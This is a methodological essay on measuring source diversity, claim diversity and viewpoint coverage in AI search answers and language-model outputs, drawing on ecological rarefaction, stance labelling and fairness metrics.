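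Oddly, making the shares more equal can lower the Rao–Stirling score. In the example with two copies and one independent site, the effective number is 2 when the copies receive 25% each and the independent site 50%, but 1.8 when all three receive equal shares. Stirling wanted diversity always to increase with evenness, but Rousseau (2018), in *A new method for diversity measurement*, calls this result "perfectly natural" once similarity counts. That seems right for an audit, since equal shares would give two-thirds of the citations to copies of one report.

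The complaint that the results depend on the distances is harder to answer. Even closely related studies have measured distance differently. *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) used straight-line distances between journals on a two-dimensional map, while a similar project on patents compared citation patterns directly. Rafols and Meyer call the choice "inevitably value laden". Stirling accepted this and presented the formula as a way to explore how conclusions change under different views of what matters. In an audit, that means publishing the result for several distance measures.

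Reporting the three parts separately avoids having to weight them. *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* attributes the conflicting findings in its field partly to earlier studies that treated interdisciplinarity as a single property. A system might cite more sites after an update while the sites become more alike, and a combined score could hide both changes. But the separate parts share a flaw with DIV, because none of them changes when a copy and an independent site swap shares. *Interdisciplinarity and research on local issues* (2013) used the three parts alongside Rao–Stirling, and auditors would benefit from doing the same.

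*Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index* (2022) also gives a way to split a Leinster–Cobbold number into richness (variety), evenness and similarity. The method is for similarities that fit a branching tree, like those between species with common ancestors. Distances between websites based on text or audiences will rarely fit one. For most audits, the practical choice is to report the number of sources, their evenness and their average distance, along with the order-2 effective number for each distance relevant to the claim. The auditor should choose those distances before seeing the results, because with five to pick from, they could easily find one that favours either system.

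## Comparing systems that cite different numbers of sources

The number of different domains a system cites depends on how many citations the auditor collects. Suppose one system picks each citation at random from 10 equally likely domains, and another picks from 100. After 20 citations each, the first will on average have cited 8.8 different domains and the second 18.2. The second system draws on ten times as many domains but looks only about twice as diverse, because 20 citations can cover at most 20 of its 100 domains.

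Systems can cite very different numbers of sources even when they answer the same questions. Sielinski sent 200 queries about running gear to three systems each day, and the median answer contained 40 citations for Gemini, 22 for Perplexity and 5 for OpenAI's search product. Gemini produced roughly 8,600 citations a day and OpenAI roughly 1,200. Cutting Gemini's list to 1,200 wouldn't make the comparison fair, just as equal sample sizes didn't for the two invented systems above. An equal limit leaves out more sources from a system that has many rare ones. Many of Gemini's sources were rare, with 713 domains appearing on only one of the nine days and 146 on all nine.

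### How complete a sample is

When samples differ in size, ecologists compare them at equal completeness, measured by sample coverage. Here, coverage is the share of a system's citations that go to domains already in the sample. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good later published it.

The sample itself contains the information needed to estimate coverage. Set aside one citation at random. Its domain is missing from the rest of the sample only if the system cited that domain exactly once. If f₁ is the number of domains with one citation and n is the total number of citations, the chance that the rest of the sample already includes the domain is 1 − f₁/n. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, use a slightly more accurate version, which also includes f₂, the number of domains with exactly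 two citations:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

In a sample of 100 citations, System A cited ten domains 10 times each. It cited no domain only once, so its estimated coverage is 1.0 and the sample looks complete. System B, also with 100 citations, cited ten domains 6 times each and 40 domains once, so f₁ is 40, f₂ is 0 and the estimated coverage is 1 − 40/100 = 0.60. B's sample is clearly incomplete, because the next citation would have an estimated 40% chance of going to a new domain.

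### Equal size and equal coverage

Rarefaction means reducing samples to a common standard before comparing them. The auditor doesn't have to discard citations at random, because a formula gives the average over every possible subset of m citations:

expected number of domains = Σᵢ [1 − (n − xᵢ choose m) / (n choose m)]

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to domain i, and the fraction is the probability that the subset misses that domain. If the auditor keeps 50 of B's 100 citations, each of the 40 rare domains has a 50% chance of appearing in the subset, so on average the subset includes 20 of them and nearly all of the ten popular ones.

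| Citations kept from each system | Domains in A | Domains in B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 29.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 5.0 |

B comes out ahead at every size, but the ratio depends on how many citations the auditor could afford to collect.

To compare the systems at equal coverage, the auditor reduces A's sample until its coverage falls to 0.60, the same as B's. This leaves about nine citations, from an average of 6.4 domains. B has 50 domains, nearly eight times as many.

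The systems with 10 and 100 equally likely domains show why this ratio is more reliable. Twenty citations from the first system give a coverage of 88%. The second needs about 210 citations to reach the same coverage, and by then it has cited 88 domains, exactly ten times the first system's 8.8. Chao and Jost proved that comparisons at equal coverage, unlike comparisons at equal size, always get this kind of case right.

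The choice can have a large effect on real data. Chao and Jost reanalysed two samples of tropical beetles, one of 976 beetles from second-growth forest and one of 237 from old-growth forest. The second-growth sample contained 140 species and the old-growth sample 112. Reduced to 237 beetles, the second-growth sample had about 70 species. Reduced to the old-growth sample's coverage of 65%, it had 31. The old-growth sample therefore had 0.8 times as many species as the second-growth sample in the raw counts, 1.6 times as many at equal size and 3.6 times as many at equal coverage.

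### When to extrapolate

Comparing systems at equal coverage can discard a lot of data, as when it leaves only nine of A's 100 citations. The alternative is to predict what a larger sample from B would contain. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, advise going no further than double the original sample when counting sources (order 0). They consider it safe to extrapolate effective numbers of orders 1 and 2 to a sample of unlimited size, because these depend less on rarely cited sources.

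For B, the formulas predict about 89 domains after 200 citations, but only 62% coverage. No domain in B's sample has exactly two citations, so there is no sign that new domains are running out. An auditor needs to collect more answers from B.

Predictions for an unlimited sample can also be sensitive to small changes in the data. The last column below shows the results if four of B's 40 rare domains had been cited a second time.

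| System B | In the sample | Estimate for an unlimited sample | Estimate with four second citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 50 | at least 822 | at least 210 |
| Order 1 | 34 | 126 | 75 |
| Order 2 | 25 | 33 | 35 |

Four extra citations cut the estimated number of domains by three-quarters, while the estimated coverage moves only from 0.60 to 0.65. It is much easier to estimate how often a system cites unseen domains than how many unseen domains there are, since a thousand of them could share 1% of the citations. Order 2 barely changes, and its estimate needs only a short formula:

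D = n(n − 1) / Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1)

Order 1 is less reliable here than the general advice suggests. In *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages*, Chao, Kubota and colleagues recommend estimating a community's true diversity only when there are enough data for the curve of diversity against sample size to level off. Otherwise, they recommend comparing communities at equal coverage.

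### Confidence intervals and citations from the same answer

An ordinary bootstrap cannot draw a domain that the sample missed. Chao and colleagues therefore estimate how many domains are missing and how often the system cites them, then add those domains to the list before resampling. For the beetles at equal coverage, this kind of bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.23 for the ratio of 3.6, and a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 4.0.

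All these formulas assume that each citation is an independent draw, which is false for citations in the same answer. Suppose 50 answers each cite two pages from one website, and no website appears in more than one answer. Every website has two citations, so f₁ is 0 and the estimated coverage is 1.0, even though every new answer would probably cite a new website.

Ecologists face the same problem with plants that grow in clumps, and Chao, Kubota and colleagues suggest recording only which species occur in each plot, then treating the plot as the unit. In an audit, each answer takes the place of a plot. The coverage formula stays the same, except that f₁ and f₂ become the numbers of domains that appear in exactly one and exactly two answers. The n in f₁/n becomes the total number of appearances, counting each domain once per answer, and the n in n − 1 becomes the number of answers. The 50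 answers then have an estimated coverage of 0 instead of 1.0. Rarefaction and the bootstrap should also sample whole answers, or all the answers to a question together if the auditor asked each question several times.

*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied rarefaction by run to 50 shopping questions, each asked 15 times. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells audits of this kind. For Perplexity's Sonar, a single run included a median of 88% of the websites that the API listed as sources over all 15 runs, but only 59.5% of the websites that the answers cited in their text. A single run therefore looks fairly complete or quite incomplete depending on which list the auditor counts.

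Those percentages are shares of what 15 runs found, and they may have missed a great deal. In four older sets of 24 runs, which used GPT and Gemini with web search, a single run found only 16% to 23% of the websites. The largest set contained 97 websites, and the standard estimate of the true number was 164 or more.

### The diversity of claims in 27 language models

The largest application of these methods to language models counts claims instead of sources. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures how many different claims models make about a topic. It tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families on 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and 125 were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Berlin Wall. For each topic, every model responded to the same 200 prompts (for instance, a request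 for an essay), once from memory and once with retrieved web text. The 1.7 million responses contained 70 million claims, or about 40 per response.

The analysis had three steps:

1. A language model split each response into single claims, working through three sentences at a time.
2. A second program grouped claims that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. It compared each claim with the six most similar earlier ones.
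3. The researchers treated each group as a species and calculated the effective number of order 1, after reducing the models' samples on each topic to the lowest coverage that any model had reached.

Testing for mutual entailment avoids matching contradictory sentences just because their wording is similar. For example, a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and the same sentence with "not" added score 0.94 for text similarity, but neither entails the other.

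As a baseline, Wright and colleagues put the text of the top 40 Google results for each topic through the same steps. These pages had an average effective number of 3,110 claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which means that GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than search. (A news account, ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), gives the right totals but calls the chatbots "at least 18.7% less diverse".)

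The gap was much larger for most models. All models together averaged about 940 claims from memory and 1,600 with retrieval. Retrieval therefore raised diversity by 70%, but the typical model still reached only about half the level of search. These numbers describe what many people would see in total if they asked about a topic in 200 different ways. They don't show that one person would learn more from Google than from one answer, because few people read 40 pages of search results.

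Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 was more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o, and Gemma 3 was also much more diverse than its predecessor. This is evidence against the common worry that models are becoming more uniform. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the study can't show whether later models have become as diverse as search.

Retrieval helped most on general topics and on topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. It helped more for countries whose topics had more diverse search results, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers searched from the United States, which may have given them a poorer selection of pages about some of the other countries. They also compared the claims that models made from memory with Wikipedia articles in English and the local language. For five of the eight countries they could test, the claims reflected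 the English article significantly more. The claims did not reflect the local-language article significantly more for any of the eight.

Small models were more diverse than large ones. Medium-sized models had about 910 claims, while small ones had 219 more and large ones 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Small models may also seem more diverse because they make more mistakes, since the method counts false claims the same as true ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models, so the comparison can't include GPT-5.

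Splitting text into claims and grouping them also introduces errors. Another language model, whose ratings correlated moderately with people's, checked both steps. It rated the split claims 4.69 out of 5 for accuracy and found that splitting missed an average of 0.25 claims per three-sentence passage. It rated the groups 4.17 out of 5 for shared content and judged that 13.8% of the ungrouped claims it checked belonged in an existing group.

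That last error matters most for these estimators. A claim wrongly left on its own is counted as a species seen once, which lowers the estimated coverage and raises the estimated diversity. Comparisons would probably still be valid if the error were equally common in every system. But 40 web pages by different authors may word the same fact in more ways than a single model does, so the program could miss more matches among the web pages and overstate the diversity of search.

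There is also an error in the opposite direction. The search results usually had lower coverage than any model's output, and Wright and colleagues didn't extrapolate them, so the figure of 3,110 comes from a less complete sample. They conclude that the true gap is at least 18.7%. That is right if coverage is the only problem, but grouping errors could make the gap smaller.

The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. When Wright and colleagues compared whole responses by text similarity, with no splitting or grouping, search was still more diverse than the models. But the benefit of retrieval, the effect of model size, and most of the rise over time disappeared. They attribute this to text similarity being too coarse a measure. The Shannon example makes that plausible, but those three findings still depend on the claim method.

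## Measuring which viewpoints are covered

A system could make many different claims about zoos and still leave out the arguments against having them. To score how well it covers viewpoints, an auditor first needs a list of the viewpoints on the question and a reliable way to tell which of them a page or an answer contains.

### For and against, a scale, or a list of reasons

In *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020) label pages on an example question, "Should zoos exist?", using a seven-point scale. The scale runs from −3, the view that every zoo should close at once, to +3, the view that there is nothing wrong with zoos and there should be more of them. A score of +1 represents the view that zoos have faults but benefit society. An auditor could instead record only whether each page is for or against zoos, or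 list the separate reasons that people give.

Suppose two answers cite eight pages each, and the auditor's list contains eight reasons.

- Answer A cites four pages at +1, all arguing that zoos save endangered species, and four at −3, all arguing that captivity harms animals.
- Answer B cites six pages at +2, which between them mention endangered species, education, research and family outings. It also cites two pages at −2, one about captivity and one arguing that the money would do more good in wild habitats.

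| Measure | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages for and against | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
| Average on the seven-point scale | −1 | +1 |
| Reasons covered | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Answer A is perfectly balanced by a count of sides, but it leans against zoos on the scale because the opponents it presents are vehement and the supporters are lukewarm. Answer B leans equally far in favor of zoos but gives three times as many reasons. Counting sides is enough to show that answers hide one side, but judging how well readers would understand the dispute requires examining the reasons.

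Draws and colleagues give a zero, the middle of the scale, to pages without an opinion, pages that set out both sides, and irrelevant pages. Ten good overviews of the debate and ten irrelevant pages would therefore get identical labels. An auditor should use separate codes for these three cases and count a page that argues both sides towards both.

### Who writes the list

The best-known list of viewpoints is in BERDS, a benchmark that Chen and Choi (2024) introduced in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* to test retrievers, the programs that pick documents in response to a query. It has 3,208 questions from a debate website, a collection of opposing arguments and US opinion surveys, with an average of 2.3 viewpoints each. GPT-4 wrote most of the viewpoints. Survey questions that had offered several degrees of support ended up with one viewpoint for and one against.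 Chen and Choi inspected 60 examples and found minor errors in two, but this kind of check is better at catching a badly worded viewpoint than a missing one.

Another approach is to ask people. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, surveyed a representative US sample of 1,208 people on 60 questions and grouped them by their views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* instead breaks people's free-form responses into an open list of single claims that don't overlap. Both lists depend on who took part, so a list drawn from Americans may omit a position that is common in India.

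The riskiest source for a list of viewpoints is the output of the systems being audited. Kirsten and colleagues had a language model extract concepts from the search engines' results and answers, then measured how many of those concepts each engine mentioned. This method can compare engines, but it can't detect a viewpoint that all of them omit, because that viewpoint never gets onto the list.

Invented viewpoints can also earn credit when the list is long. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore argues that coverage needs to be paired with validity, meaning evidence that people really hold the views. Suppose the list has five viewpoints and an answer presents eight, four of which are on the list. Coverage is 4/5, or 80%, and validity is 4/8, or 50%. The four extra viewpoints may be inventions, or the list may be incomplete, so someone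 should read them before counting them against the system.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated clearly both what a model should do with disagreement and whose views counted. Only four of them tested whether answers cover the range of views, and all four did so for a population as a whole rather than separately by country or social group.

### How reliable stance labels are

People often disagree about whether a page contains a viewpoint. For BERDS, two sets of human labels for 176 pairs of documents and viewpoints agreed in 85% of cases. This sounds high, but most documents did not contain the viewpoint, so agreeing on "no" was easy. The labellers answered "yes" about 17% and 23% of the time, and random answers at those rates would agree in about 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

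κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Chen and Choi report 0.56, so the labellers' agreement was only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect.

The best language models did about as well as a second person. Chen and Choi measured this with F1, which combines the share of a labeller's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases the labeller finds. GPT-4 scored 67.8 out of 100, and a second human, tested on a smaller set of pairs, scored 65.8. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a program that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time without finding any viewpoints.

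For the benchmark itself, Chen and Choi used Mistral-7B, a cheaper model they had trained on GPT-4's labels. It scored 62.2. Its published accuracy and rate of "yes" answers imply that it missed about 40% of the cases people had marked "yes" and wrongly answered "yes" in about 7% of the others.

Labelling errors do the most harm when they fall mainly on one side. Suppose an answer cites ten pages for zoos and ten against, and the labeller recognises 90% of the supporting pages but only 60% of the opposing ones. The audit will report nine for and six against, so a balanced answer will appear to favour zoos. Auditors should therefore report error rates separately for each side, and for each language in a multilingual audit.

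*PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models also overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints and misread concessions. Misreading concessions can cause errors on the seven-point scale. A page at +1 typically opens by admitting that zoos have faults, and a model that gives too much weight to this admission will score the page below zero.

Figures for agreement between human and model judges are hard to compare across studies. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.62 in a similar search setting. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report 0.88 for their automated judge, but that is a rank correlation, which measures only how closely the order of the judge's scores matches the order of people's. It would be just as high if the judge rated everything too generously.

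Some studies combine labels from different labellers. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), an experiment on how search results and AI-generated podcasts influence attitudes, reused existing seven-point labels for three moderately controversial topics and used Google's NotebookLM to label the sources for highly controversial ones. An auditor who does this should have both labellers label some of the same pages, because otherwise an apparent difference between topics could be caused by a difference in how the labellers judge pages.

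### Scoring a ranked list

Readers pay most attention to the top of a list, so an auditor may want to know whether one side gets the best places. Draws and colleagues proposed the normalized discounted Jensen–Shannon divergence (nDJS) for this. It compares the mix of viewpoints in the first page, the first two pages, and so on with the mix in the whole list:

nDJS = (1/Z) × Σᵢ JSD(Pᵢ, Q) / log₂(i + 1)

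Pᵢ is the mix in the first i pages, and Q is the mix in the whole list. The logarithm gives more weight to the top places, and Z, the sum of all the weights, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two mixes are. If R is the average of the two and H is Shannon entropy in base 2, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(R) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

This measure is 0 when two mixes of viewpoints are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a list has two pages that support zoos, followed by two that oppose them.

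| Pages so far | For | Against | JSD from the whole list | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.311 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.311 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0.021 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.43 |

Multiplying each divergence by its weight and adding the results gives 0.518. Dividing by the total weight of 2.56 gives a score of 0.20. If the two sides alternate, the score falls to 0.13. It can't reach 0, because the first page has to support one side. Putting the four pages in random order gives 0.15 on average, which is a better reference point than 0 for such a short list.

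Now suppose the list has ten pages, all in favour of zoos. However many pages you count from the top, the mix is the same as in the whole list, so every divergence is 0 and so is the score. By this measure, the one-sided list is fairer than any list that includes both sides. The formula tests whether a page's viewpoint affects its position, and that can't happen when there is only one viewpoint.

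Replacing Q with a baseline from outside the list fixes this. With an even split as the baseline, the ten supporting pages score 0.31, worse than the two-and-two list at 0.20 or the alternating one at 0.13. If the baseline were 90% in favour, the same ten pages would score only 0.05, so the result can depend on the choice of baseline, which the next section discusses.

Even badly skewed lists can get low scores. Draws and colleagues simulated rankings of 700 pages with seven viewpoints. The score was about 0.03 when viewpoint had no effect on rank, 0.07 to 0.09 when one viewpoint was pushed to the bottom, and 0.18 to 0.21 when one viewpoint filled the top. (Their text swaps the last two cases, but the weights they used to draw the pages show that the order given here is correct.) An auditor who reads 0.08 as "8% unfair" would miss that one viewpoint had been pushed to the bottom.

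The divergence also ignores how far apart the viewpoints are. Suppose half the baseline's labels are −2 and half are +2. The divergence is 1 for any list that shares no labels with the baseline, whether that list is half −3 and half +3, all 0, or all +3. The Wasserstein distance is better here because it measures the average number of steps the labels would have to move to match the baseline. For these three lists, it is 1, 2 and 3, respectively. However, it assumes that every step on the scale is equally large.

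In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) used this distance to compare the opinions in retrieved forum posts and hotel reviews with an outside baseline, the opinions in the whole collection. The distance fell by 18% to 48% when they labelled the opinions in each document before indexing it.

### Scoring coverage

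Chen and Choi use a simpler measure, MRecall, which checks whether a retriever's top five documents include every viewpoint on the list. A question scores 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. If a question has more than five viewpoints, the documents need to include only five of them. The final score is the average over all questions.

Suppose there is one viewpoint for zoos and one against. A set of four supporting documents and one opposing document scores 1, as does a set of three and two, while five supporting documents score 0. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the measure depends on whether a view is present, not on its share of the documents. It is also strict for long lists, since a set of documents that covers seven of eight reasons scores 0, the same as a set that covers none. For an open list of reasons, the share of reasons covered is more informative.

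The best retriever found every viewpoint for about 40% of the questions. The pages with the missing viewpoints were mostly available, but the retrievers ranked them too low. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 documents from several retrievers, the pool contained every viewpoint for 89% of questions with a large web archive and 81% with Google results, but only 63% with Wikipedia. When a retriever found only one side, that side usually supported the proposition in the question. Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar lean of about 58.5% towards supporting stances in another benchmark, PIR.

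All-or-nothing scoring makes labelling errors more serious. If Mistral-7B wrongly answers "yes" 7% of the time and its errors are independent, then when none of a question's five documents contains the opposing view, it will wrongly report the view in at least one of them about 30% of the time. If exactly one document contains the view, the model will credit the set with the view only about 70% of the time. The 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate, although errors in the two directions partly cancel out.

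Later results on BERDS may not be comparable with the original ones. *MULTI3IR* (2026) used only the 1,000 questions based on opposing arguments, because only that part of BERDS includes labels showing which documents contain which viewpoint. For the other questions, a model judges which viewpoints each document contains. Comparing BERDS scores therefore requires knowing which questions each paper used and who or what did the labelling.

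Researchers apply a related idea, Overton pluralism, to the text of an answer. The Overton window is the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its answer presents all the reasonable positions in that range. Poole-Dayan and colleagues test this by asking people to rate how well an answer represents their own view. Their benchmark counts a group as covered if its members' average rating is at least 4 out of 5. If four groups give averages of 4.3, 4.1, 3.6 and 2.8, the answer covers two of the four and scores 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would raise the score to 0.75, so the auditor should set the threshold in advance.

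The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest. More than half of the groups therefore did not feel adequately represented by a typical answer. People's own ratings are stronger evidence than a model's judgement that a viewpoint appears in the text, since an answer can mention a position in terms that its holders would reject. However, people may also give low ratings because they dislike the answer for other reasons.

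Coverage is also different from neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that this benchmark's scores had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. An answer about zoos can be neutral by saying only that opinions differ, but it would leave out both supporters' and opponents' reasons.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes a further problem with automatically matching an answer to a list of viewpoints. Sentences about the same question share many words, so a program may match several different sentences to one viewpoint. Fu, Son and Bogunovic therefore mask words from the question and allow each sentence and each viewpoint only one match.

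### What audits have found

The simplest measure is whether an answer opens by taking a side. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions began with a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The questions included whether armies should use robots and whether to restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. The opening matters because it is the part readers are most likely to see. However, an answer that opens with a yes or no may still present the other side further down, and the measure misses one-sided answers that open differently.

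*DeepTRACE* (2025) assessed systems in "deep research" mode, in which they run many searches and write a long report. It classed 54.7% of GPT-5's answers to debate questions as one-sided, 63.1% of YouChat's and 94.8% of Copilot's. These percentages aren't comparable with those for AI Overviews because the definitions differ, but they show that answers can still be one-sided after a long search.

Kirsten and colleagues found that generative engines covered about as many concepts as ordinary search. The engines mentioned between 71% and 78% of the concepts on the pooled lists, compared with 78% for the ten ordinary results. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for high coverage. But the engines often mentioned different concepts from ordinary search, with an average overlap of only 60% to 68%.

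This finding is weak evidence about viewpoints. A concept such as "conservation" fits both the claim that zoos save species and the claim that they fail to, so an answer could cover every concept while presenting only one side. The comparison also used only the title, address and short excerpt of each ordinary result. Reading the full pages added concepts, some less relevant to the question.

Kirsten and colleagues also labelled the direction of answers to 209 yes-or-no questions. Across the generative engines, 55% of answers were affirmative, 19% negative and 26% mixed. All ten ordinary search results had the same label for only 16% of the questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that ordinary search leaves disagreement visible. The results do show some disagreement, but ten results will seldom be unanimous even when they lean heavily one way. If each result independently had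 an 83% chance of being affirmative, all ten would be affirmative about 16% of the time. Many of the questions were also factual, such as whether two Spanish regions share a border.

The side an answer takes can change from one run to the next. Even with randomness set as low as each system allowed, between 9% and 27% of answers changed label within five minutes, depending on the engine. Auditors therefore need to run a question several times to determine which side a system takes on it.

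A model's ordinary answers may also show much less variety than it can produce on request. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models to write about, for example, a well-known chemist. Ten separate requests produced between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. They also tried getting ten responses by forbidding names already used, by asking follow-up questions, and by requesting several answers at once. Each method produced more valid names for every model, though requesting several at once helped least. Some models invented people when pressed, and 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were invalid.

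Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with perspectives on moral situations, which are contested in a way that names of chemists aren't. Explicitly asking for several perspectives raised the coverage score of a small Qwen model from 16.6 to 27.2 and that of a small Llama model from 17.4 to 21.2. An audit should therefore report results for ordinary questions, which show what most users get, separately from results for requests for all sides, which show how much better the system could do.

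The user's stated opinion can also affect which viewpoints are covered. In the study of crowd discussions, models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief. In Chen and Choi's tests, retrievers returned more documents from one side when the query stated that side's position. Someone who asks "Why are zoos cruel?" may therefore get a narrower answer than someone who asks whether zoos should exist. An auditor can measure the difference by testing both versions of the question.

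Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, found that models with standard retrieval gave less varied answers than models working from memory, and that making the retrieved pages more diverse did not solve the problem. This seems to conflict with Wright and colleagues' finding that retrieval increased the diversity of claims by 70%, but the two studies used different measures. Hu and colleagues use text similarity and the share of claims that are distinct, while Wright and colleagues estimate the number of distinct claims. Ten answers that make 50 claims, 20 of them distinct, have a share of 40%, while ten short answers that make ten claims, all distinct, have a share of 100%. This share measures how repetitive the answers are, but not how many viewpoints they cover.

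Few studies have labelled the stance of the pages that AI answers cite. The studies above mostly label the answer, and the closest comparison, by Kirsten and colleagues, labels excerpts from ordinary search results. Filling this gap would take a moderate amount of work. An audit of 100 debate questions with eight citations each involves 800 pages. Two people could label a third of them, and a model could label them all. The labellers should label the stance of the cited passage separately from that of the whole page, because an answer may cite a page from a campaign to close zoos only for the number of people who visit zoos.

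## Choosing the standard of balance for a contested topic

Suppose an auditor has labelled an answer about a proposed policy and found that 70% of its space supports the policy, 20% opposes it and 10% takes a mixed view. To decide whether this is balanced, the auditor has to compare it with the mix that the answer ought to have had. A simple measure of the gap is half the sum of the absolute differences:

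distance = ½ × Σ |share in the answer − share in the baseline|

The distance is the fraction of the answer's space that would have to move to another view to match the baseline. If the baseline is an equal split between the three views, the differences are 0.37, 0.13 and 0.23, so the distance is 0.37. The table adds three other invented baselines.

| Baseline | Support / oppose / mixed | Distance | Space for support |
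|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.37 | 37 points too much |
| Public opinion | 50 / 40 / 10 | 0.20 | 20 points too much |
| Expert opinion | 90 / 5 / 5 | 0.20 | 20 points too little |
| Web pages on the policy | 70 / 20 / 10 | 0 | exactly right |

The answer over-represents support relative to the public standard and under-represents it relative to the expert standard, but the distance is 0.20 in both cases. Reports should therefore always give the direction of the difference along with the distance.

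Research can establish what each baseline contains, but choosing which one an answer should match is partly a value judgement. *Diversity of What?* (Vrijenhoek et al.) describes a conflict in media studies between "reflection", where coverage mirrors the distribution of views in society, and "openness", where every idea gets equal attention. An answer can achieve both only if society is evenly divided.

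The categories also have to mean the same thing in the answer and the baseline. The last 10% in a poll may have no opinion, while a mixed passage in an answer presents arguments for both sides. Dropping that category from both leaves 78% support in the answer and 56% among the public, which raises the distance from 0.20 to 0.22.

### Six baselines

Equal space requires no data about who believes what. It gives undecided readers a good chance to compare the arguments on their merits, and it protects unpopular views that may turn out to be right. But the result depends on how the auditor divides up the views. For example, if opposition to a policy is one of three views, splitting it into opponents who call the policy too expensive and opponents who call it unfair raises the opposition's share of the space from a third to half.

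Public opinion is an attractive standard when the dispute is about what a society should do, because it gives no special weight to journalists, academics or website owners. Researchers have used it to test language models for several years. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that compares models' leanings with opinion polls. But the public can be wrong about facts, and poll results depend on the country and the wording of the question. Giving each view space in proportion to its support also leaves almost no room for small minorities. In a ten-sentence answer, a view held by 4% of people would get less than half a sentence, which is too little to explain it.

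Expert opinion is usually the best guide to what is true, but it is hard to decide who counts as an expert, and on questions of value it is doubtful that anyone should. Counting how many experts agree can also misrepresent the evidence. If every expert thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, a yes-or-no survey will show unanimous support, and a model answer that matches the survey will leave out the experts' doubts.

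The mix of views on the web is a good baseline for testing whether the system itself added bias. In the example, the system passed on the mix it found, so a developer who wanted a different one would have to correct for the web's mix. But the web over-represents people with the time or money to publish, and an organised campaign can change the mix by posting more pages.

"Supply" can also refer to several collections. Vrijenhoek (2023), in *Do you MIND?*, examined data from Microsoft's MSN News, where an unexplained first step picks candidate articles and a recommender then ranks them. News made up 30% of all the articles but 23% of the candidates, while lifestyle articles rose from 4% to 17%. One recommender's top eight articles were 21.5% news, so it looks neutral when compared with the candidates but biased against news when compared with the full collection. An auditor of AI search must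 likewise choose between everything on the web, the pages in a search index and the pages the model received.

Ordinary search results are much easier to collect, and they show what many users would otherwise have seen. Wright and colleagues used them as the baseline for the diversity of claims. Search results are useful for testing whether AI has changed what people read, but a search engine's choice of sources may also be biased. Yang found that Perplexity cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones. A comparison with search results could have shown whether they had a similar imbalance, but not whether that imbalance was fair.

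Wikipedia's rule of due weight is a compromise between these standards that allows minority views without exaggerating their standing. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim et al., 2025) quotes the policy, under which editors should draw on reliable sources, show how much support each view has and avoid "a false impression of parity". However, the rule gives no percentages, so an auditor has to estimate them by counting reliable sources, and the result depends on whose list of reliable sources the auditor uses.

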